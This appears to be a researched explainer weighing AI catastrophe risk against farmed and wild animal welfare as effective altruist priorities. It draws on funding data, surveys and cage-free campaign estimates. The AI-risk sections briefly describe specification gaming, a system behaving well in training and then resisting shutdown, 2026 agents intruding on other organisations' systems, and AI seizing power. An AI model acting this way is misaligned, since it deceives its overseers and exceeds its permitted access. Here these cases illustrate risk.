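# AI risk versus farmed and wild animal welfare as cause priorities

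## The two causes and how they came to be compared

Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with their money and working years. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Global health and poverty dominated the movement's early years. Two other causes have since grown alongside them: preventing a catastrophe from advanced AI, and reducing the suffering of animals on farms and in the wild. Both draw on the same pool of donors and graduates, and even people who share most other views disagree about which should come first.

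### What the work consists of

An AI catastrophe means human extinction, or the permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by AI. Much of the work to prevent it is technical research on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. For example, if a company tells an AI system to reduce customer complaints, the system might hide the complaint form, which reduces complaints without making customers any happier. Researchers fear that a similar mismatch could be fatal in a system able to run laboratories or armies. Some also study "control", meaning ways to get useful work safely out of a system whose goals nobody trusts.

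The largest funder of this research is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports grants of $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a laboratory that pioneered work on control.

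Policy work aims at laws and standards for the companies that build AI, while campaigners go further and press governments to slow AI development. The two overlap in the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of who funds what in the field, lists these priorities, which include liability laws and labelling requirements as well as speed limits, veto committees and off-switches.

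Within animal welfare, farming gets most of the attention. People slaughter more than 88 billion land animals a year for food, according to Founders Pledge's *Animal Welfare Fund*. Advocates rely heavily on corporate campaigns, which use public pressure and negotiation to get companies to adopt animal welfare standards, such as buying no eggs from caged hens. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) credits the organisation's grants with improving the lives of over 3 billion farm animals, largely through commitments of this kind. Advocates also seek similar standards through legislation; the EA Animal Welfare Fund (2025), a smaller grantmaker, gives Slovenia's ban on cages as an example. Companies and scientists are also developing alternative proteins, by making meat from plants or growing it from animal cells, in the hope that shoppers will buy less farmed meat once the substitute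 is as good and as cheap.

Wild animal welfare is the study and improvement of the lives of wild animals, including harms that humans do not cause, such as disease, hunger and floods. It is still mostly research. In notes from the *Wild Animal Welfare Meetup (Spring 2020)*, Cameron Meyer Shorb, then deputy director of Wild Animal Initiative, lists the open questions as which animals are sentient (able to have experiences that feel good or bad), what their lives are like, and what humans can do to help them. Wild Animal Initiative's main approach to these questions was to build an academic field called "welfare biology". Other projects at the meetup were about as basic. One analyzed what harms wild animals across Canada, and another assessed existing methods for helping animals in floods.

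### How effective altruists compare causes

The usual framework breaks the value of an extra dollar into scale, tractability and neglectedness:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}}}_{\text{scale}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% more resources}}}_{\text{tractability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}}_{\text{neglectedness}}$$

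The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation is true by construction. It splits one hard question into parts that people can estimate separately. Suppose that solving one problem completely would be worth 1,000 units of good, and the world spends $10 million a year on it. Solving a second problem would be worth 10,000 units, and the world spends $1 billion a year on it. Suppose also that in both fields each 1% of extra resources solves another 0.1% of the problem. An extra $1 million then raises the first field's resources by 10%, solves 1% of the problem and does 10 units of good. The same money raises the second field's resources by 0.1% and does 1 unit of good. The extra money does more good on the smaller problem because much less is already spent on it.

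The arithmetic for comparing AI and animals is easy, but the inputs are hard to estimate. Comparing scale requires a common unit for a hen's suffering and human extinction, and no such unit is generally accepted. Coefficient Giving has used a version of the same logic for years. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes in the Coefficient Giving letter that the aim is for each additional dollar to do roughly the same amount of good in any of its funds, and to move money towards the higher return when it doesn't. He says the organisation does this within cause areas and "sometimes" across them, which reflects how much harder it is to compare different causes.

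The tractability of AI safety is hard to assess because nobody will ever observe most of the catastrophes that a grant might prevent. Effective altruists handle this with expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If one charity is certain to get 100 hens out of cages and another has a 1% chance of getting 20,000 out, the second has the higher expected value, at 200 hens, but a 99% chance of achieving nothing. Which cause a donor supports has a lot to do with how comfortable they are with that kind of bet.

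The case for prioritizing AI risk also relies heavily on the ideas of transformative AI and value lock-in. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for example by doing most of the world's scientific research and fitting a century of invention into ten years. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability instead, as AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Most people expect AGI to be transformative. Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values shapes the future for a very long time and nobody can change it. For example, a world government could build its constitution into the AI systems running its courts and police, and leave no one the power to amend it. If that constitution treated hens as property, they would remain property for as long as the systems ran.

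### How AI rose in priority

The best record of opinion inside the movement is the Effective Altruism Survey, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Its respondents are volunteers, so it describes the people who care enough to fill it in. In 2015, global health and poverty was clearly the leading cause. Ratings of most causes then rose until 2020. People also switched causes. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series: Cause Prioritization* found that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57% had left global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. Moss and Schmiess, reporting on the 2020 survey, found more support for longtermist causes, those whose payoff lies mainly in the far future, among people who described themselves as more engaged. Involvement might change minds, or people with other priorities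 might drift away, and a yearly snapshot cannot distinguish between these explanations.

By 2022, global poverty and AI risk were the two highest-rated causes, according to *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, which covers the 2022 survey and a 2023 supplement. About 1,850 people rated the causes in the 2024 survey, and by then AI risks had caught up with global health and poverty. About 35% called AI risks a top priority, compared with 30% for global health and 21% for animal welfare.

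Most causes' ratings have fallen since 2020. AI risks and animal welfare are the only two whose ratings rose between 2022 and 2024, so the ratings do not support the idea that AI has pushed animals aside. Animal welfare ranked among the highest-rated causes for the first time in 2024. When the 2023 supplement asked how the movement should divide its resources, respondents on average gave 23.2% to AI risks, 18.7% to farm animals and 5.1% to wild animals. The two animal causes together received 23.8%, slightly more than AI.

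In the 2024 survey, respondents who thought it likely that ants can feel pain rated animal welfare higher. Those who prioritized the very long-term future, or who were comfortable with low-probability, high-impact bets, rated AI risks higher. These are correlations among people already in the movement, but they suggest that the split has more to do with people's views on animal minds, the long-term future and unlikely outcomes than with how much they care.

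Institutions shifted toward AI more than opinion did. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on high-impact careers, had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but still researched and promoted work on many others. On 20 March 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours and Bowerman, 2025) announced that the organization's proactive effort would now go to helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It argued that AI companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, that the risks were large, and that few people were working on them. *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours, 2025) adds that there is a window for influence before laws and norms settle.

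80,000 Hours kept its old articles up and its job board open to other roles, but it said it would do "little to no investigation" into careers outside AI. It acknowledged that those areas would become more neglected as a result, and referred readers to Animal Advocacy Careers, among others. It also called the decision a bet that might not pay off. After January 2026 it changed its stated timeframe from "by 2030" to "within the next decade", but kept the same strategy. It now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and gives neither period more than a 50% chance. A delay of a few years makes work on AI less urgent, but does little to weaken the case for doing it.

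Berger's views moved in the same direction. Berger was at first sceptical that AI risk was as important or tractable as colleagues believed, but wrote in March 2026 that people who expected AGI soon had made much more accurate predictions.

### Where the money goes

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Berger warned in March 2026 that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by September Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI in 2026, with $352 million in August alone. Farm animals received about 9% of its funding in 2025, or roughly $90 million of a total just over $1 billion, so AI received about four times as much. The organisation is also significantly increasing its farm animal giving in 2026, but even if it doubled that budget, AI would receive more than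 five times as much.

The entries in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Many entries are best guesses, some money is counted twice because it passes from one fund to another, and the table excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. The threefold growth is probably still real, since most of it comes from a few large funders.

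Animal work receives much less funding. Founders Pledge estimates that work on factory farming receives under 0.1% of global philanthropy. The EA Animal Welfare Fund expected to give out just over $6 million in 2025, significantly more than the year before. Wild animal research receives even less. EA Funds' *April to June 2025* grant report describes it as having little support from major funders, especially since Open Philanthropy left the field.

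Animal advocacy gets about 7% of effective altruist funding, according to a tally that combines *Historical EA funding data* (2025) with newer figures for the biggest grantmakers. That is less than a third of the share survey respondents say it should get. The tally depends on who counts as an effective altruist funder, and its 2025 figures include extrapolations from partial records. AI also received less than respondents wanted, while global health got more than twice the share they preferred, so the tally does not show that AI funding came at the expense of animal advocacy. Global health funding is still growing, and Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) reports a $1 billion commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell's recommendations. AI's shortfall may well have closed during 2026.

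With these sums in the formula, the growth of AI funding counts against further AI donations. If tractability stays fixed, a field that triples its budget gets about a third as much from the next dollar. Coefficient Giving argues that tractability has risen because better AI models made safety experiments more productive. In its view, technical work had been limited mainly by a shortage of useful ideas, but by early 2025 the main limits were money and talent. By September 2026, however, the organisation named its own staff time as its main constraint and reported more promising projects than people to work on them. If that is right, AI safety is now much shorter of people than of money, and a donor and a graduate choosing a career could reasonably favour different causes.

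Three views compete for both of them:

- Present animal suffering comes first, because it is happening now on an enormous scale and known methods reduce it cheaply.
- AI catastrophe comes first, because it could end or permanently derail everything that comes after it, and the time to prevent it may be short.
- AI will decide what happens to animals, so the two causes merge, and the most important thing anyone can do for animals is to influence how AI develops and whose interests it serves.

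## The case for putting present animal suffering first

People who put present animal suffering first start from facts that anyone can check today. Farms keep billions of animals in conditions that hurt them, donors spend very little on changing this, and campaigns have already helped get more than a hundred million hens out of cages. Simnegar (2023), in *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare*, made this case to Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Simnegar was challenging its spending on global health, however, and accepts that AI risk is a major concern. Ranking animals above AI requires the further premise that relieving suffering that is certainly happening is better than slightly changing the odds of a catastrophe that may never come.

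### Farmed animals and what they undergo

People slaughter at least 88 billion land animals each year. Roughly four in five are broilers, the chickens raised for meat, which Simnegar puts at 69 billion a year. Broilers are a smaller share of the animals alive at any one time, because each lives only about 45 days. At that lifespan, 69 billion deaths a year mean about 8.5 billion broilers alive on any given day. Laying hens live much longer, and there are about as many of them as there are people. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a research review for animal advocates, puts the cage-free share of the world's hens at 16%, which leaves well over 6 billion in cages.

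A conventional "battery" cage gives each hen less floor space than a sheet of paper. *TELL CORPORATE EXECS*, a 2026 petition by The Humane League, a major campaigning charity, describes birds who cannot walk or spread their wings. The cage has no nest box, no perch and nowhere to bathe in dust. A hen typically spends about 15 months there, laying about 280 eggs a year.

Most broilers live uncaged in crowded sheds, and much of their suffering comes from their breeding. They reach slaughter weight in six or seven weeks, and many go lame because their legs cannot support so much weight at that age.

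Advocates often measure animal suffering in hours of pain. Simnegar quotes an estimate that a laying hen spends hundreds of hours of her life in "disabling" pain, and a broiler about fifty. Disabling pain is the second-worst of four grades used by the Welfare Footprint Project, a research group. An animal cannot ignore it and can do little else while it lasts. The broilers' hours come to about 400 a year for every person on Earth. Researchers infer these hours from injuries and behaviour, so the totals are uncertain.

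### How a corporate campaign works

Egg farmers rarely rebuild their barns unless their customers demand it, and shoppers rarely demand it because few know how the hens live. Campaigners therefore target the companies between farmers and shoppers. A supermarket chain buys from many farms, so one decision by the chain can change conditions for millions of hens.

A good campaign target is a large company that sells to the public under its own name and cares what the public thinks. *Better for Animals*, a 2025 evidence review by Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities, adds that campaigns probably work best where a few retailers sell most of the food, sales leave records that can be checked, and producers are too scattered to resist together. The demand should also be easy to understand and audit, like "no cages", because an auditor can see whether a barn has cages.

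The campaign usually begins in private. Advocates show the company evidence (often undercover footage), point to competitors that have already switched, and offer help finding suppliers. If the company refuses, they go public with petitions, protests and negative publicity. They may also pressure its suppliers and business partners, which campaigners call secondary targeting. A company that gives in publishes a pledge with a deadline, and its rivals then face pressure to match it. Most cage-free pledges date from 2015 or later, and the most common deadline is 2025.

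Getting companies to keep the pledge takes much longer. Leading US restaurants and convenience stores that went fully cage-free took about six and a half years on average, according to Faunalytics. In the meantime, advocates read company reports, check with suppliers and publish rankings. *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026) describes a ranking from The Humane League that puts Hershey and Campbell's in a "Hall of Fame" and Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods in a "Hall of Shame". The latter two removed their policies and missed their 2025 deadlines.

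Companies that stall may face a second campaign. Ahold Delhaize, the fourth-largest US grocery chain, had postponed its 2025 deadline, and after such a campaign it committed to a new deadline of 2032. Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* reports that Kroger also missed its 2025 pledge. In November 2026, Animal Equality's *Kroger's reputation is on Keith's watch* asked supporters to lobby an executive who helps shape the chain's public image.

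### Two estimates of what a dollar does

Šimčikas (2019), in *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar*, a study for Rethink Priorities, covered the hen and broiler campaigns of all charities in all countries from 2005 to 2018. The unit is the chicken-year, one year of life of one chicken. For hens, the calculation comes down to this:

$$\frac{\text{hen-years}}{\text{dollar}} = \frac{(\text{hens under pledge} - \text{hens cage-free anyway}) \times \text{follow-through} \times \text{years of effect}}{\text{cost}}$$

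Šimčikas thought that 79 to 180 million of the hens under pledge would have been cage-free anyway, which left 240 to 390 million whom the pledges could help. He expected companies to deliver for 48% to 84% of them. He also expected the change to last 4 to 36 years, with a mean of 15, before something like a new law, a bankruptcy or a shift in diets made the pledge irrelevant. The hen campaigns cost $36 to $84 million, including undercover investigations and overheads. The middle of each range, with the mean for the years, gives

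$$\frac{315 \text{ million} \times 0.66 \times 15}{\$60 \text{ million}} \approx 52 \text{ hen-years per dollar.}$$

Šimčikas put the whole ranges into his model instead of the midpoints and got 12 to 160 hen-years per dollar for hen campaigns, 0.2 to 90 chicken-years for broiler campaigns, and 9 to 120 for both together. He gave each range a 90% chance of containing the true value. Many of the inputs are informed guesses, and the highest estimate of how many years the effects last is nine times the lowest.

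Mills and Sweeney (2025), in *It Only Takes 50 Cents*, report The Humane League's own estimate that it spared about two hens from cages for each dollar it spent on cage-free campaigns from 2015 to 2024. They estimate how many eggs each company uses in a year and divide by 281, the number a caged hen lays in that time. They then multiply by the share of its pledge the company has fulfilled, counting unreported progress as zero, and halve the result to account for the role of other groups and new laws. The spending covers both winning and enforcing pledges. The charity has not published the underlying data, so outsiders cannot check the result.

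The two results look far apart mainly because they use different units. Dividing a year's eggs by the eggs one hen lays in a year gives the size of the flock a company needs at any one time. "Two hens" therefore means two places in a flock, and when one hen dies another takes her place. Two places kept cage-free for 15 years equal 30 hen-years, or about 24 birds, since a hen spends about 1.27 years in the laying barn. Dividing the other result, 52 hen-years per dollar, by the same 15 years gives about 3.5 places per dollar.

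| | Hens out of cages at any one time, per dollar | Hen-years per dollar if the change lasts 5 years | Hen-years per dollar if it lasts 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mills and Sweeney | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| Šimčikas (midpoints) | 3.5 | 17 | 52 |

Enforcement probably explains much of the remaining gap. Šimčikas left out the future cost of holding companies to their pledges, while The Humane League had been paying that cost for years. Compassion in World Farming, another campaigning charity, estimates that follow-up makes up half the total cost of a pledge. Including it would therefore double Šimčikas's cost and cut his 3.5 places to about 1.7. The Humane League also counted only the progress it could verify, whereas Šimčikas had to predict future progress.

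The Humane League does not multiply by years. Its campaigners believe that caged hens have almost no chance of getting out without advocacy. If they are right, each place stays cage-free for many years longer than it otherwise would, which is a reason to multiply by a large number.

### What became of the pledges

Sarfas (2025) reports in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* that companies had fulfilled 92% of the cage-free pledges due by 2024, up from 89% a year earlier. But about 40% of all cage-free pledges, more than a thousand, fell due in 2025. By February 2026, companies had fulfilled 64% of the pledges due by the end of 2025, according to Faunalytics.

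The 64% figure makes recent progress look better than it is, because it includes all the older pledges. Animal Charity Evaluators counted about 2,750 cage-free pledges in September 2025, of which 1,116 were due that year and 1,400 were already fulfilled. Together with the fulfilment rates, these counts suggest that companies had met only about three in ten of the pledges due in 2025. They may have made unannounced progress on some of the others, since they were publishing nothing about their progress on 58% of the pledges due that year.

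Counting hens measures progress better than counting pledges, because a pledge can cover a single hotel or a national supermarket chain. Cage-free hens rose from about 6% of the US flock at the start of 2016 to 46%. Keeping every pledge would have required 62% to 80% of the flock to be cage-free, and Šimčikas thought that 18% to 26% would have been cage-free without corporate campaigns. Using the midpoints of those ranges, the campaigns promised a rise from 22% to 71% and have delivered about half of it. That is in the lower half of the 33% to 85% range he predicted for the United States. Laws also deserve part of the credit, since ten states now restrict cages or the sale of caged eggs and he allowed for only four.

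Progress in Asia is much slower. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release from advocates, lists ten multinationals that promised to go cage-free worldwide by 2025 and have not confirmed doing so in Asia. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2% of its US hotels complied with its commitment in 2025, compared with none in Greater China. Unilever says it now buys only cage-free eggs for Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania is 7%, from 2023, and it plans to drop its worldwide target. Sodexo has extended its deadline to as late as 2035 in some countries. Mukha (2026), in *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China*, finds that most companies with 2025 pledges in China have not met them. Lagardère Travel Retail announced in 2026 that it had gone fully cage-free worldwide, but according to EIN Presswire (2026), 62% of its eggs in Asia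 were physically cage-free. It covered the rest with credits, which pay farmers for cage-free eggs that other customers eat.

Companies have done worst on their broiler pledges. The Better Chicken Commitment requires slower-growing breeds, more space, better housing, more humane slaughter and outside audits. By February 2026, companies had fulfilled 6% of the commitments due by the end of 2025 (35% in Europe and 1% in North America). More than 350 others are due in 2026. Šimčikas had guessed that companies would keep their promises for 24% of the broilers covered, which now looks optimistic. The main obstacle is the slower-growing breeds, which cost more to raise. The 6% figure excludes partial progress, such as that of British companies that have given birds more space but kept the fast-growing breeds. Companies can meet such standards, since the whole Dutch chicken industry meets a higher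 one.

### What the next dollar would do

Both estimates are averages over past spending, but a donor needs to know what the next dollar will do. In a 2023 reply to Simnegar, Open Philanthropy's head of global health and wellbeing grants estimated that the marginal opportunity in farm animal welfare was about a fifth as cost-effective as Šimčikas's average, because funders had already covered many of the strongest opportunities. That discount reduces the range of 9–120 chicken-years per dollar to roughly 2–24. Open Philanthropy did not publish the calculation, but it was the largest funder in the field and saw more proposals than anyone else, so its judgement deserves weight.

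The companies that still use cages have resisted longest. In India, most people buy eggs from informal sellers, so campaigners have no supermarket chain to target. On the other hand, charities don't have to pay again to build up their staff and expertise, and wages are lower in most of the countries where they are now expanding. There may also be a tipping point. Once most of a region's buyers refuse caged eggs, farmers have little reason to build new cages, and even companies that never made a pledge end up buying cage-free.

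The four-fifths discount may already account for enforcement being harder, so applying it on top of a doubled cost could count the same problem twice. Even if the next dollar does only a tenth as much good as the average one, Simnegar thinks campaigns far outperform the best global health charities. That conclusion depends on how much a hen's suffering counts relative to a person's.

### What would have happened anyway

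Campaigns deserve credit only for changes that would not have happened without them, or would have happened later. Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy assumed in 2016 that cage-free campaigns brought change forward by five years, and called this assumption very conservative. An earlier Animal Charity Evaluators model used a mean of 5.6 years for corporate pledges in general. Using five years instead of Šimčikas's 15 lowers the midpoint for hens from 52 hen-years per dollar to 17.

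The evidence that campaigns cause pledges comes mostly from case studies. In 2018 Founders Pledge found that many large companies announced cage-free pledges right after campaigns targeted them, sometimes in joint press releases with the campaigners, and that pledges largely stopped when campaigning paused. Faunalytics describes a study of 44 countries over 13 years that links each new pledge to a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the cage-free share of hens, after allowing for the effect of laws. At that rate, the 413 or so cage-free pledges that US companies had made by the end of 2018 would explain about 14 points of the 40-point rise in the US cage-free share. This extrapolation is crude because the average pledge across the 44 countries may be very different from an American one.

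Canada suggests what might have happened in the United States if the campaigns had been weaker. Its egg industry has largely moved to "enriched" cages, which have a perch, a nest box and about 20% more space, and only 18% of its hens are cage-free. In March 2015, just before the wave of US pledges, a coalition backed by McDonald's and other large US food companies had largely endorsed the same kind of cage. Laws may not arrive soon without pressure either. The European Union banned battery cages from 2012 but still allows enriched ones, and Humane World for Animals' *EU delays on cage rules prolong hens’ suffering* describes a campaign in November 2026 for a long-delayed law against cages. This evidence makes five years look low for the United States, but it cannot establish 15.

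### How much better life is without a cage

A chicken-year "affected" is a year of a chicken's life that a reform improves, though the bird may still have a bad life. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, made a rough guess, for illustration, that leaving the cage improves a hen's life by 25%. On that assumption, four affected hen-years do as much good as one additional hen-year of life. Doubling the 25% would double the value of every estimate above.

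More hens die in cage-free barns than in cages, at least while farmers are learning to run the barns, and some farmers build new barns without emptying their old cages. Slower-growing broilers live longer in poor conditions, and more of them must be alive at any one time to produce the same amount of meat. Šimčikas cites a 2018 estimate that cage-free and broiler reforms have a 5% to 10% chance of doing harm. Animal Charity Evaluators thinks that, for hens, having room to move and behave naturally significantly outweighs these problems, and it considers it highly likely that both reforms make chickens' lives significantly better.

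The organisation rates corporate campaigns "very promising" overall, with moderate confidence. Most of the evidence comes from laying hens in the United States, and the ranges the organisation cites for chicken-years per dollar match Šimčikas's, so they do not count as a separate estimate. It also warns that campaigns may look better than other advocacy partly because pledges are easy to count.

The long-run effects of reforms are less well understood. Reforms raise the price of eggs and meat, which seems to reduce consumption slightly, and studies of public attitudes find either no effect or slightly more concern for animals. But a reform could make people comfortable with farming, or give the industry good publicity. Šimčikas thought campaigns might affect whether people still farm animals thousands of years from now. He called this extremely speculative and could not tell whether the effect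 would be good or bad, but acknowledged that even a small chance of it could outweigh all the effects he had counted.

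## The case for putting AI catastrophe first

Šimčikas treated the effects a chicken campaign might have thousands of years from now as too speculative to count. Many people who put AI first do so mainly because of effects that far in the future. Others care mostly that AI might kill everyone now alive, or think that survival has to come before other problems because nobody can undo extinction. These arguments have different premises, so an animal advocate can reject one and accept another. All three depend on AI catastrophe being a real possibility, and the irreversibility argument also depends on it being fairly soon.

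### The evidence that AI is dangerous

Developers train an AI system by scoring what it does and adjusting it to score higher, which can produce a system that scores well for the wrong reason. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes a model that learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the model still headed right. Early failures of this kind did little harm because people could shut the system down or retrain it. People who prioritise AI risk fear that a much more capable system would recognise shutdown as an obstacle to its goal, behave well during training, and resist once it was strong enough.

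AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, have now caused trouble outside the laboratory. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, reports that agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems in several incidents during 2026. These intrusions are far less serious than a takeover, and an agent may break in simply because that is the quickest way to finish a task. But alignment researchers have long worried about systems that take forbidden shortcuts, and three leading companies failed to stop their agents from taking them.

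AI capabilities may also soon grow faster. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) explains why this matters so much to many leading researchers: AI that does AI research could build better AI, which would do the research even faster. The employees see a real risk that capabilities will outrun anyone's ability to understand or control AI. They have some interest in making their products sound powerful, but they were asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development.

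Experts disagree widely about how large the risk is. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 who answered, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. (The AI models in the title probably echo what people have written, so their 10% adds little.)

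That survey predates the AI agents of 2026, and some specialists now sound more alarmed. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade above 10%, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". People who choose to work on AI safety were probably more worried than most to begin with, but the unease extends beyond them. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

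However, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that only 3% of researchers were most worried about existential risk. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5%, because someone who sees a one-in-twenty chance of extinction may still worry more about harms that look almost certain.

### The argument from future people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts reducing existential risk first because of the size of the future. An existential risk threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what the future could have been. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* recounts his view that minimizing such risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for anyone who wants the greatest total welfare and is neutral about risk.

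Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, attach numbers to this. Their smallest estimate of the future assumes that humans stay on Earth for a million years, with 10 billion lives per century. That comes to 10<sup>14</sup> future lives. They then assume a 0.1% chance of AI catastrophe this century, which they consider highly conservative, and guess that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur:

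$$\underbrace{0.1\%}_{\text{chance of catastrophe}} \times \underbrace{1\%}_{\text{share prevented}} \times \underbrace{10^{14}}_{\text{future lives}} = 1 \text{ billion lives per \$1 billion}$$

That is one life per dollar, compared with about $4,000 per life for bednets against malaria. Their larger estimates allow for some chance that humans settle space or that conscious digital minds exist:

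| Estimate of the future | Expected future lives | Lives saved per $100 of AI safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted (Earth only) | 10<sup>14</sup> | 100 |
| Low | 10<sup>18</sup> | 1 million |
| Main | 10<sup>24</sup> | 1 trillion |

Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they have no hard evidence for how much $1 billion would reduce the risk. They also wrote when the largest funder was spending under $30 million a year on AI risk. Coefficient Giving is now on track to commit more than thirty times as much in 2026, so the next $1 billion probably reduces the risk less. But if it achieved only a hundredth of the reduction they guessed, AI work would still save 40 times as many lives per dollar as bednets, even on the restricted estimate. To reverse the result, they have to combine that small future with a 0.001% chance of AI catastrophe and assume that $1 billion removes only 0.001% of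 that chance. They consider that combination unreasonable, though they accept that others dispute this.

Bednets are the only near-term alternative in this calculation. Greaves and MacAskill set factory farming aside to avoid comparing species, and they count only the future lives of humans and of descendants with similar moral status, including digital ones. An animal advocate would question the premise that the future will be good on balance. If it contains enormous numbers of suffering animals, its total value could be negative, and a longer future would then be worse.

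Their best answer is that an AI catastrophe need not leave the future empty. An AI system that seized power might settle other star systems and fill them with other AIs. Or a dictator might use an AI army to take over the world, then hand power to an AI built to preserve the dictator's ideology. Either way there would be a vast population, and work on AI would affect how well those beings live. This argument applies even if the future will be bad, because it would still be better to make it less bad. To reject the argument, an animal advocate has to say that a future under human control would be no better for animals, or for sentient beings generally, than one under a misaligned AI.

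The argument also assumes that a civilisation which survives AI will last. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that estimates of this kind are inflated, and a short calculation shows how much depends on later risk. Suppose that each century contains *v* lives and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. If humanity gets through this century, the expected number of lives from now on is

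$$v + v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + \dots = \frac{v}{r}$$

Suppose each century has 10 billion lives and a 10% risk, which is Toby Ord's estimate for AI alone over the next hundred years. The total is then 100 billion lives, a thousandth of the restricted estimate, and the same $100 saves 0.1 lives. That is still four times as many as it would save if spent on bednets, but it is no longer clear whether it does more good than spending on hens.

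People who accept the future-lives argument reply that the risk will probably fall, because a civilisation spread over many planets would be hard to destroy and well-aligned AI could help manage other dangers. They don't have to be confident about this, since even a 1% chance that the risk drops to almost nothing adds 10<sup>12</sup> expected lives on the restricted estimate, ten times the 100 billion, and far more on the others. This reply is hard to resist for anyone who always follows expected value, but people who distrust conclusions that rest on small chances of enormous benefits can reasonably reject it, and would need a different reason to put AI first.

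### The argument from people alive today

Shulman and Thornley think the possible deaths of billions of living people are reason enough to try to prevent a catastrophe, without appealing to future lives. They object that the future-lives argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, which no democracy would accept.

Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies use for road safety to AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together. They propose spending about $400 billion on prevention over ten years and assume this would cut the risk of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. For a US population of 330 million, that saves about 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion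 after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. The benefit exceeds the cost, and about 80% of it goes to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic.

This is a good argument that governments spend too little on prevention. It is much less useful for ranking causes for a donor, who can save a life for far less than $7 million. Worldwide, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save five million lives, at $80,000 each. Even a cut of 0.5 points would cost $16,000 per life, four times the cost of saving one with bednets. These figures omit the smaller pandemics that the package would also prevent.

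AI work may be better value than the package as a whole. Shulman and Thornley budget only about $10 billion for it, though they don't estimate how much of the package's risk reduction it would provide. Reducing the risk of extinction by one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) saves an expected 800,000 of the roughly eight billion people alive today. Saving that many with bednets would cost $3.2 billion. AI safety work would save them more cheaply if it could remove a basis point of risk for less than that, but how much this would cost is disputed.

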